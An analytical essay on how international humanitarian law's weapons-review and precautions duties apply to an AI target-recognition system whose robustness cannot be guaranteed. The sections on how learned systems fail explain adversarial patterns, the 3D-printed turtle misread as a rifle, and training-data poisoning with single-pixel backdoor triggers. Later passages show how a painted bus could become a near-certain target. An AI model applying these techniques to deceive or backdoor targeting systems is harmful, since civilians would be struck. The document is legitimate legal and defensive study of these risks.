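# Feasible precautions for AI weapons whose robustness cannot be guaranteed

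## The legal duties and the technical problem

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places two duties on a state that wants to use a new weapon. Before fielding the weapon, the state must check whether its forces could use it lawfully. When its forces attack, they must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians. Both duties are set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

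Suppose a state has developed a system that recognises military vehicles in drone images. The system does well in trials, but its engineers know that certain patterns on an object can make the system misidentify it. For example, it may mistake a delivery van for an armoured carrier, or the reverse. The engineers have trained the system to resist the patterns they have found. They expect that others exist, and nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely. May the state field the system, and if so, what must it do first?

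This is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its robustness is how far it keeps performing correctly when its inputs are unusual or someone has deliberately altered them. The patterns are a known vulnerability, a weakness that the developer or user knows of, whether or not a fix exists. The state might use the software in an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it, or for decision support, where the system proposes targets and a person decides. The duty to take precautions applies to both kinds of attack.

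### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of the Protocol applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Lawyers call this check a weapons review.

The words "some or all" matter because a state may not field a new weapon that it finds unlawful in all circumstances, as poison is. Most weapons are unlawful only in some circumstances. A 2006 guide to weapons review from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use lawfully against a target in the middle of a town. The reviewer of such a weapon should attach conditions to the approval, which then go into the rules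 of engagement or operating procedures. The treaty prescribes no review procedure, and states run their reviews in different ways.

In an Article 36 review, the state must examine the weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This distinction is hard to apply to the vehicle recogniser. When an opponent's painted pattern deceives the software, the soldiers who launched the drone have used it as its designers intended, and the opponent has caused the error. Armies have long laid smoke against laser-guided bombs and jammed radar, so interference of this kind seems to be part of a weapon's expected use, although the text of Article 36 does not settle the point.

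### The duty to take precautions in attack

Article 57 is longer, and its parts apply to different people at different times. In outline:

- Paragraph 1: in all military operations, the parties must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Paragraph 2(a)(i): those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not protect it.
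- Paragraph 2(a)(ii): they must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental harm to civilians or at least keep it to a minimum.
- Paragraph 2(a)(iii): they must not launch an attack from which they expect excessive civilian harm.
- Paragraph 2(b): the attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
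- Paragraph 2(c): it must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.
- Paragraph 3: where several targets offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The list is based on two older principles, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the latter. Proportionality permits some harm to civilians near a lawful target, but forbids an attack when the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

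Constant care is the vaguest of the duties, and some lawyers read it as only a statement of purpose. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty, set out in paragraph 1, must have some effect of its own because its wording is broader. Paragraph 2 refers to attacks, while paragraph 1 refers to military operations, which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. The argument matters for learned systems because so much of what determines their behaviour happens long before an attack. However, the wording does not directly answer whether training a classifier counts as part of a military operation.

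The duty to verify is the one closest to what recognition software does. According to Quéguiner, a state need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the best means reasonably available to it. In case of doubt it must get more information before attacking, and an air raid on mere suspicion breaches the duty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, adds that the duty covers two separate questions: whether a certain kind of object counts as a military objective, and whether the particular object targeted is of that kind. NATO got the second question wrong in 1999 when it struck the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, which its planners had mistaken for another building. Wolf reasons that if the duty covered only the first, legal question, careless identification could lawfully undo the most careful legal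 work. A vehicle recogniser answers the second, factual question, and its lack of robustness can make that answer wrong.

Paragraph 2(b) depends on somebody being able to notice a mistake in time. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver who has orders to fire on a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver is not permitted to fire anyway on the assumption that the planners took the civilians into account. An autonomous weapon system has no driver, so someone must arrange beforehand for a supervisor or a second sensor to catch such errors. This is a problem when a classifier has been deceived, because it gives no sign that it has made an error.

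### What "feasible" means

The standard definition of "feasible" is "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Delegates discussed the term at length at the 1974 to 1977 conference that drew up the Protocol. The present definition emerged from a disagreement over a broad reading that the British delegation proposed when states were signing the Protocol. Under that reading, the relevant circumstances included those that affect the success of military operations. Quéguiner recounts that this seemed to allow an army to put its military interests ahead of humanitarian ones. By the time the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it had changed its declaration to include humanitarian considerations alongside military ones.

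Other governments filed their own declarations, which the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, collects in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Canada in 1990 and Germany in 1991 used almost identical words. Belgium, in 1986, had described feasible precautions as those that the circumstances of the moment allow, including military considerations "as much as humanitarian ones". Algeria mentioned neither kind of consideration and referred to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. In 1996, states adopted the common definition in a binding text, Article 3(10) of the amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That protocol regulates mines, booby-traps and similar devices, so it does not govern a vehicle recogniser, but it is good evidence of what states take "feasible" to mean.

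The agreed definition does not say how much military inconvenience excuses how much danger to civilians, but it does have a fixed lower limit. Wolf points out that an army may cite military inconvenience only as a reason to forgo an additional precaution, and only if the attack would still satisfy distinction and proportionality without it. A state therefore may not argue that telling civilians from soldiers is too burdensome.

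Germany's declaration states that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time, not with hindsight, and Canada's is similar. This standard favours the attacker for most battlefield errors, but it offers less protection when a vulnerability was already known, because the information existed in the engineers' files before the attack. The declarations differ on what counts as available, and the difference could decide a case. Austria's refers to the information "actually available" when the commander decided, while Belgium's also covers what the commander could feasibly have obtained. A commander whom nobody told about the painted patterns therefore has a fair defence under the Austrian wording, but under the Belgian wording it matters whether the commander could have asked. Neither wording excuses the state itself. Quéguiner notes that responsibility extends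 along the whole chain that leads to an attack, and that an intelligence service answers for unreliable information it passes on. By analogy, a procurement agency that kept a test report to itself would struggle to use the commander's ignorance as a defence.

An attacker who hits civilians by honest mistake after taking all feasible precautions has not broken Article 57, but one who hits them through negligence has. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal went a little further, writing that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. A developer might rely on this passage to defend a system that succeeds in 98% of trials. Quéguiner reads it more narrowly, arguing that each incident still needs examination and that an attacker whose precautions have led to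 civilian losses has to adjust them so that the losses do not recur. An error that engineers can reproduce at will is hard to classify as an honest mistake.

### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, so equivalent rules can bind them only through customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

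Customary and treaty law differ fairly little on precautions. An Israeli military speaker, in a personal capacity, said it is widely accepted that custom requires certain precautions in attack, but that states disagree about the customary rule's exact scope and phrasing compared with Article 57 (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL, 2021). Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is likely customary in both civil and international wars. According to the ICRC's guide, custom also forbids disproportionate attacks and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

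It is more doubtful that customary law requires states to review their weapons. According to the ICRC's guide, every state arguably has this duty, because a state can hardly obey the ban on using unlawful weapons without checking whether its weapons are lawful. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds the evidence for a customary rule weak. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, so most parties to the treaty appear to neglect their duty to do so. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has praised legal review as the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful weapons, but has not called it an obligation.

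Buchan still finds a narrower duty to review weapons in Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. This obligation is also custom, and Buchan reasons that a state cannot meet it if it fields weapons without examining them. The duty requires a review only before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon. The review also needs to cover only IHL, whereas an Article 36 review covers all the international law that binds the state. A non-party that fielded the vehicle recogniser would therefore have more room to dispute its review obligations than the rules governing the attack.

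### How a learned system goes wrong

An image classifier takes in a picture, which to a computer is a grid of numbers, and returns a label with a score. Developers train it on hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures rather than giving it a description of a tank. The training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished program contains many statistical associations between pixels and labels. Some correspond to things a person would point to, such as a turret, but others may involve the background or faint textures that happened to appear with tanks in the training pictures. Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that a model can be right most of the time while relying on features that are irrelevant, misleading or imperceptible to people.

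Small changes can mislead such a program because a photograph contains so many numbers, each with a slight influence on the score. Many changes too small to see can together change the result from one label to another. Kwik cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which an average distortion of about 0.0065 was enough to make a classifier mislabel the pictures. A person comparing the original and altered versions side by side could not tell them apart.

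In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the effect with a solid object. They 3D-printed a turtle that people would easily recognise but that was designed to fool an image classifier. Google's classifier labelled photographs of it "rifle" with about 90% confidence, and continued to do so as the researchers turned it. Earlier work had altered image files, which show an object from a fixed angle. The turtle result suggests that a drone circling a vehicle could be deceived even though it sees the vehicle from many angles.

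The 90% is the classifier's own score for its answer, and the object's design had raised that score. A rule that allowed a strike only above 80% confidence would still have allowed a strike on the turtle. However, Google's classifier sorted everyday photographs, and the researchers could make any object they liked. Their result shows that a lasting physical deception is possible, but not how often an opponent would succeed against a military system in the field.

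Most failures of learned systems involve no opponent. Every classifier makes errors, even on images similar to those it was trained on, and trials can measure how often. Kwik observes that no system is fully reliable and that IHL does not demand perfection.

Classifiers can also fail in conditions missing from their training data, such as a snowfield, a new paint scheme, or a region with unfamiliar lorries. Armies are especially exposed to this problem because labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce. Human observers also do worse in bad conditions, and may mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, but a commander can guess when they will struggle. A classifier's failures are harder to predict, since it might cope with the heaviest snow and then misidentify a vehicle because of a bumper sticker.

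An adversarial input, such as the turtle, is an object, image or signal that someone has altered, often in a way people do not notice, to make a learned system err. An opponent can use one without access to the system by placing it in the scene the system observes, for example as a patch on a uniform or a banner on a building.

Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the finished system misbehaves. Kwik compares it to an enemy secretly editing a squad's training programme so that the soldiers always rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. Their commander cannot discover the flaw until they encounter a red carpet. An AI system with this kind of flaw, which engineers call a backdoor, works normally until a chosen trigger appears. One group of researchers built a system for reading handwritten digits that classified every digit as an 8 when a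 single pixel appeared in the corner of the image. Poisoning requires some access to the training data, but perhaps not much, because developers gather data from the internet and pay outside workers to label it.

These failures put a state in different legal positions. It can measure ordinary error and allow for it when estimating civilian harm. A poisoned system may pass a review conducted in good faith, because nobody knew there was anything to find. With adversarial inputs, the state knows the weakness exists but not which patterns will trigger it. The engineers in the opening case are in this last position, so they can't quite plead ignorance or rely on a measured error rate.

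Who is harmed also depends on the type of error. In a false negative, the system fails to recognise a real target, which mainly harms the deployer, the party that fields the system. In a false positive, it treats a civilian person or object as a target. Kwik gives the example of a pattern that makes the system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market. The adversary, the opponent who tries to mislead the system, may only want the deployer to waste ammunition and may not care whether the shots hit a bus or a tree.

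Deceiving the enemy is generally lawful, as when Yugoslav forces set out decoys for NATO's aircraft in 1999, and a bomb that misses because of a decoy is still the attack of the side that dropped it. By the same reasoning, the deployer keeps all the duties of an attacker when a pattern makes its classifier misidentify a target, and it must allow for any deception it can foresee. The Oslo Manual, a restatement of the law published by a group of experts in 2020, shifts responsibility to an adversary who deliberately steers another side's weapon against chosen targets or against civilians. Kwik would make this shift depend on whether the adversary could foresee the harm. Even where the adversary has acted unlawfully, the deployer must keep taking precautions, because one side's breach never releases the other from its duties to civilians.

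### Four views of what the duties require

Some lawyers would let the state field the recogniser if its reviewers first limit where and how forces may use it and tell commanders about its weaknesses. William Boothby, whom Kwik quotes, reads the Protocol as requiring a state to do everything feasible to keep such systems robust against known kinds of interference that would make their use indiscriminate. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. The strictest view is that the ban on indiscriminate weapons in Article 51(4) of the Protocol rules out any weapon whose failures are unpredictable, because nobody can reliably direct it at a military objective.

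## How states review new weapons

Reviewers of the vehicle recogniser must in effect choose among these views, because the state needs them to approve it, reject it or set conditions. Reviews tend to follow the same order in different countries. Reviewers first decide whether the item needs a review, then look for a rule that specifically bans it. If they find none, they assess it against the general rules for all weapons, study the test data and give a decision.

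Lawyers disagree about how formal the review process must be. The ICRC's guide interprets Article 36 as requiring states to keep a standing mechanism ready to examine new weapons. Buchan thinks a state may instead convene a committee for a single weapon, or leave the review to one official. Even a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser's help, though probably not an AI weapon. Commanders in the field can rarely question the engineers, and may not know the human rights and environmental law that also binds the state.

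The guide recommends reviewing a weapon first while it is still a design, again as prototypes appear, and in every case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. A state that learns late that a weapon is unlawful has wasted years of spending. The first look at an idea can be brief.

### Whether the item needs a review

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Most lawyers take a weapon to be an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Reviewers extend the term to weapon systems, meaning the weapon and its integral parts. The Netherlands and Switzerland explained in a joint 2017 paper that a missile's review covers a targeting sensor built into the missile system as a critical component. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence in the same way, because identifying an incoming rocket and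 firing at it are parts of one continuous process. An armed drone that used the vehicle recogniser to pick its own targets would have the same structure, so the drone's review would cover the software.

A means of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use their weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of AI-guided drones, and does not include the tactics of a particular unit.

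### When decision-support software falls under review

If the recogniser only marked vehicles on an analyst's screen and never fired anything, it would need a review only if it counted as a means or method of warfare. Buchan discusses three systems that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although human analysts and officers make the final decisions, Buchan classes all three as means of warfare because they help forces identify whom or what to attack. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the category.

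This test depends on how an army uses a program, so it may cover the same program in one use and not in another. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software that a state develops for its police, which the state must review once it decides the software would be useful in war. The same reasoning seems to apply to commercial language models. NOTUS's 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* states that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility. A review of the munition alone would miss this kind of error because the error is in the information.

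The United States has a narrower review, which covers only weapons and weapon systems, not other means and methods of warfare. The 1979 edition of Army Regulation 27-53, since replaced, limited a weapon system to components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". Under that wording, a recogniser inside an armed drone might qualify, but one that labels images for an analyst at headquarters would not. The same painted pattern could cause errors in both. The analyst is an extra safeguard only if they study the image instead of simply accepting the label.

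Two proposals would broaden what US policy counts as an autonomous weapon. The first, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the decision to kill increasingly lies in the software that assigns targets to many drones, and that Pentagon policy should therefore treat this software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The proposed definition still covers only software that can act without further human intervention, so a program that waits for an officer's approval would arguably fall outside it.

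The other proposal, by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), avoids the categories. They warn that arguing over whether a system is "new" or a "means" can defeat the purpose of a review. They favour a functional approach, in which the state lists what the system does, identifies the functions that international law regulates, and checks that its forces can obey those rules when they use it. This suits the recogniser better, because identifying a target is a function that Article 57 regulates whether or not a person gives the final order. However, the approach goes further than a strict reading of Article 36 requires, so a state that wants to do only the minimum can decline to follow it.

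### Specific bans and general rules

Reviewers next ask whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts the item. The ICRC's list includes poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly through fragments invisible to X-rays. It does not include target-recognition software. States have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some reviewers also consider likely future law so that their governments do not buy something they may soon have to abandon. The United Kingdom's military manual adopts this practice. Buchan regards it as prudent but not required by Article 36.

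The munition the software releases may still be on the list. For instance, the ban on unnecessary suffering restricts the use of incendiaries against people, so Buchan would approve an autonomous incendiary system only for use against structures or vehicles with nobody present.

An item that passes this stage must then satisfy the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and reviewers apply it by weighing the expected wounds against the weapon's military purpose. This rule has little bearing on the recogniser, since the missile causes the wounds. A second rule forbids weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

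The ban on indiscriminate weapons matters most for a learned system. Article 51(4) covers weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol sets a high threshold, describing a weapon "so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". A recogniser that performs well in most trials does not easily fit that description, although those who hold the strictest view read the ban differently.

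Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to apply in advance because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland. One has merely heard rustling and probably commits an indiscriminate attack. The other is crossing enemy territory, hears movement, and has intelligence that an attack is coming from those trees, and so probably does not. A reviewer cannot settle such cases in advance, but can ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully in the situations its buyers foresee, and whether it makes the commander's duties harder to carry out.

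The ICRC would also test new weapons against the Martens clause, which says that people whom no treaty rule protects are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Some lawyers treat the clause as an independent rule that can make a weapon unlawful, which would weigh heavily against machines that target people without human control. Buchan finds too little state practice to support that reading and uses the clause only to interpret other rules. The United States told other governments in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

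### What reviewers need from engineers and suppliers

A reviewer of a conventional weapon starts with its technical description, its intended targets and how it does damage. Under the ICRC's guide, the reviewer then examines the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its effects can be confined in time and space. The reviewer should also have the power to demand more information and order further tests.

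These headings also fit a learned system, but the figures under them are less informative than they are for a shell. A shell's failure rate comes from a physical process that varies little between firing ranges, whereas a recogniser's error rate depends on which vehicles, landscapes and weather the testers chose. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the training data contained, where the trials took place, and whether anyone tried to deceive the system. The reviewer should also see false positives and false negatives separately, because a single accuracy figure may not show how often the system would have marked a civilian vehicle as a target.

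Buchan adds that a good test record without an explanation for it may reflect "more luck than judgement". Engineers cannot always explain a neural network's answers, so a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a result in one setting will hold in another. Buchan also lists difficulties with incomplete, artificial or biased training data, systems that keep learning after delivery, and hostile manipulation, such as altering a school bus's appearance so that a system takes it for a military transport. In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, and if they cannot, the reviewer must impose strict conditions or refuse approval. Applied literally, this standard would be very hard for the recogniser to meet, since its engineers already know that they cannot make it fully secure.

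Much of the evidence belongs to private companies. Article 36 binds only states, so a supplier has to hand over data only if its contract or national law requires it. According to the ICRC's guide, a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review, may not rely on the seller's or another government's opinion of the weapon's legality, and should obtain all relevant data before it buys. Justin McClelland, whom Buchan quotes, warned in 2003 that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality".

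The Lieber Institute article notes that companies may hold extensive performance data that would help a review, but that contractual terms and trade secrets can keep the data from the government. A company also has a commercial reason not to disclose a list of patterns that fool its classifier. The state can address this by requiring disclosure in the contract, including failed tests and the methods testers used to cause the failures, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. If the supplier refuses, the reviewer lacks part of the evidence the guide calls for and can reasonably withhold approval on that ground.

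The state where a supplier is based also has obligations. If it examines a weapon to decide on an export licence, Buchan counts the examination as a "study" under Article 36, which triggers a review. The customary duty to ensure respect for IHL also requires the state to stop companies in its jurisdiction from supplying weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

### The reviewer's decision

The reviewer may approve the weapon, refuse it, ask for changes, or approve it with conditions of use, such as limits on where it may be used and against which targets, in what weather, or under what supervision. Australia's 2024 review guide allows a finding that a weapon is "generally lawful" subject to stated considerations for its use.

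Buchan illustrates the practice with a driverless vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders. For systems that their engineers cannot explain or secure, Buchan suggests broader limits, such as defensive use only, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control at all times. Lawyers disagree about whether such conditions are enough when an opponent is trying to make the system fail.

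The ICRC considers it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable decision from the reviewer. The Lieber Institute article describes the review as legal advice that enters a wider procurement decision alongside technical, strategic and ethical advice. The two accounts agree that a finding of unlawfulness must prevail. Officials need not buy a weapon that the review finds lawful, and may still reject the recogniser as too unreliable.

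### How national practice differs

Nobody has a reliable current count of the states that review new weapons. The figure of fewer than 20, which Buchan still uses in 2026, comes from an article published in 2019. Other states may have started since then, and some may review weapons without announcing it. Even if the true number were twice as high, most parties to the Protocol would have no known review practice.

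The Pentagon's Law of War Manual directs American reviewers to ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the weapon passes, they also look for legal restrictions on its type. None of these questions directly concerns how well a weapon withstands deception. The Pentagon deals with that in a separate policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09.

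The British Ministry of Defence reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it and that country has reviewed it. The Dutch and Swiss paper calls for reviewers to consider all the international law that binds the state, and to cover structural methods of warfare as well as weapon systems. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole service life, which is relevant to when an approval expires. As written, all three positions are broader than the American one.

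Israel's 2016 statement supporting legal reviews refers to "new weapons" in general terms and leaves open whether the term includes targeting software such as Gospel.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the most explicit of these national policies about enemies who adapt. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must also show that the system is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences. If the system cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The military services must design AI-enabled systems to resist "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

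Under the Pentagon's directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. The Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate the legal review of these systems. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need senior approval, but they must still meet the testing requirements. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so recognition software used by an analyst would have to satisfy other policies instead.

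A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is less strict. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its rules also cover fully autonomous weapons. The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. It also sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, though one office has the task of establishing them.

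The 2023 version of the directive was still current in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to issue the update, and must now review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer text may have changed the requirements described here. The scope of the revision was still under debate in July. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

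The memorandum requires the update to be consistent with a policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An update that applied this definition in full would require more than Article 36, under which reviewers consider only normal or expected use. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable a system or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. This protects against a supplier silently replacing the software that reviewers examined, but does not itself oblige the supplier to disclose weaknesses it has found.

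### Whether enemy interference is part of expected use

The ICRC's commentary limits reviews to a weapon's normal or expected use because a reviewer who had to anticipate every misuse by soldiers could hardly approve anything. That reason does not apply when an opponent paints patterns to deceive the weapon, since the state's own forces are not misusing it. Predictable deception is more like bad weather than misuse, because it is part of the conditions the weapon will operate in.

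Some state practice supports this reading. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a modified version of an approved weapon differs substantially from what officials approved. The changes that count include changes to "expected adversarial countermeasures", as well as to the intended missions, environments and targets. The Department of Defense thus treats enemy interference as one of the facts that define what it has approved. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites likewise wanted users to know the "threat context" for which reviewers had examined an autonomous weapon. The directive cannot settle what Article 36 means, because the United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it does show that reviewers can work with such a requirement.

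The main objection is that opponents can keep inventing new tricks, and requiring a reviewer to anticipate them all would recreate the problem that the rule on misuse was meant to prevent. The American wording partly addresses this by limiting the tests to realistic and practicable countermeasures. That limit is not enough for a learned system, because a pattern that defeats it may be easy to paint but impossible to guess in advance.

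The engineers in the opening case can say with some confidence that an enemy who learns about the recogniser will try to fool it with patterns, even though they can't say which ones. Expected use should therefore include this kind of interference, but the reviewer does not have to list every pattern. The reviewer has to ask what happens when such a pattern succeeds, who might be near the target at the time, and whether anything other than the classifier would catch the mistake. An enemy who breaks into the system and steers it at civilians is a harder case, since responsibility may shift to that enemy. A state that foresees the break-in still has reason to consider it in the review.

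Data poisoning fits the "expected use" rule less well. It happens before anyone uses the weapon, so the system under review differs from the one its engineers believe they have built. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether the evidence about the system is reliable, however "expected use" is defined. The relevant records show where the training data came from and who labelled them.

### Secrecy

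States generally keep their reviews confidential. According to the ICRC's guide, no state has to publish its findings or share them with other governments. But Article 84 requires parties to the Protocol to share their review procedures with one another. During the negotiations in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but few others supported the idea, so each state reviews its own.

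Outsiders can therefore compare the procedures of a few states but can rarely judge the quality of a particular review. Buchan reports doubts about whether some states perform reviews and whether those that do are equally thorough. Reviews can be hard to judge even when the rules for them are public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon was saying little about the reviews held under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 nine months after it took effect.

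States have more reason to keep a weapon review secret when the weapon uses a learned system. If a state published the conditions attached to the recogniser, or the patterns that defeated it in trials, an opponent would learn which patterns to paint. But secrecy would hide a failure to test for such patterns. It also prevents states from learning from one another's mistakes, which matters when several of them buy similar software from the same company.

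France has proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures and agree on best practices. In 2022, six states, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, proposed a set of good practices for autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute article recommends that states disclose how their reviews work even where they keep the results secret. This would show whether a state's procedure includes tests against deception, but not whether a given weapon passed them.

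NOTUS reported on a Senate defence bill, which had not yet reached the floor at the time, that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. Legislators with security clearance could then compare the test results with what happened in the field, without revealing the weapons' weaknesses to opponents.

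## The view that conditions on use are enough

A reviewer can approve a mortar even though it is less accurate than a guided missile, but may bar forces from firing it at targets among civilians. On the first of the four views, the same approach is enough for the vehicle recogniser. The reviewer approves it for the circumstances in which it works, and commanders learn its limits before they use it.

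One argument for this view is that the law does not require certainty. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that soldiers have always had to decide on incomplete information. Even firing a long-range missile involves some uncertainty, because circumstances can change before impact. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that reliability is best assessed for a certain task and a certain user, and that the result helps determine which uses are permissible rather than whether the weapon itself is acceptable.

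There is also a humanitarian argument for this view. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, record the claim that more accurate targeting software would reduce unintended harm to civilians. If the recogniser outperforms soldiers in open country, a reviewer who rejected it because it might fail in a town would give up that benefit.

### Buchan's two-part review

Buchan calls weapons review a "dyadic", or two-part, process. The reviewer first determines whether the weapon can be used lawfully and within what limits, and the findings then go to commanders as guidance for using it. Commanders need this guidance because they did not attend the trials, and reviewers rely on commanders' knowledge of the battlefield because they cannot know in advance who will be near a target. Buchan also regards the process as risk management, since it helps the state avoid responsibility for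 breaches and its soldiers avoid prosecution.

Buchan's driverless vehicle with a machine gun shows how the two parts work together. The reviewer's checklist covers speed, ground and weather, which in tests affected how well the vehicle told soldiers from civilians. Before sending the vehicle out, the commander checks the forecast and the route. If rain is coming, the commander can wait, choose another road or use a different weapon. This works because the tests measured the effect of each circumstance and the commander can observe each one before the attack.

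Buchan applies the same method to "Where's Daddy?", the Israeli software that tracks people to their homes. Attacking people at home puts others at risk even when the software has found the right person. The review should therefore warn commanders of that risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. It should also prompt them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present, or using a smaller munition.

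The vehicle recogniser would need Buchan's stricter limits (defensive use only, stable surroundings or direct human control), because its engineers know that an opponent can deceive it.

### Why a hidden pattern differs from bad weather

Trumbull tests the idea of conditions on use with an imaginary drone that circles over a chosen area until it detects an armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. The drone correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull would have the operator fly it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. In towns the operator could also fit a smaller warhead to protect people near a real target.

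None of these measures improves the classifier, so the drone would still attack an average of one in ten buses it detects. If it detected 30 in an afternoon, it would attack about three. At night and away from schools it might detect none, and the error rate would hardly matter. Keeping away from schools reduces the number of mistakes. Flying at night mostly reduces the deaths they cause, because an empty bus is still a civilian object.

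However, the one-in-ten rate comes from ordinary buses. An opponent who painted an effective pattern on a bus could make an attack on it almost certain, and could park it far from any school. A commander can see rain, but may look straight at the painted bus and notice nothing, or notice odd markings without knowing that they matter. Buchan's checklist therefore has no useful entry for patterns. Conditions that keep the error rate low, such as good weather and low speed, give little protection against an opponent who can raise it unnoticed. Conditions that limit the harm when the classifier is wrong still help.

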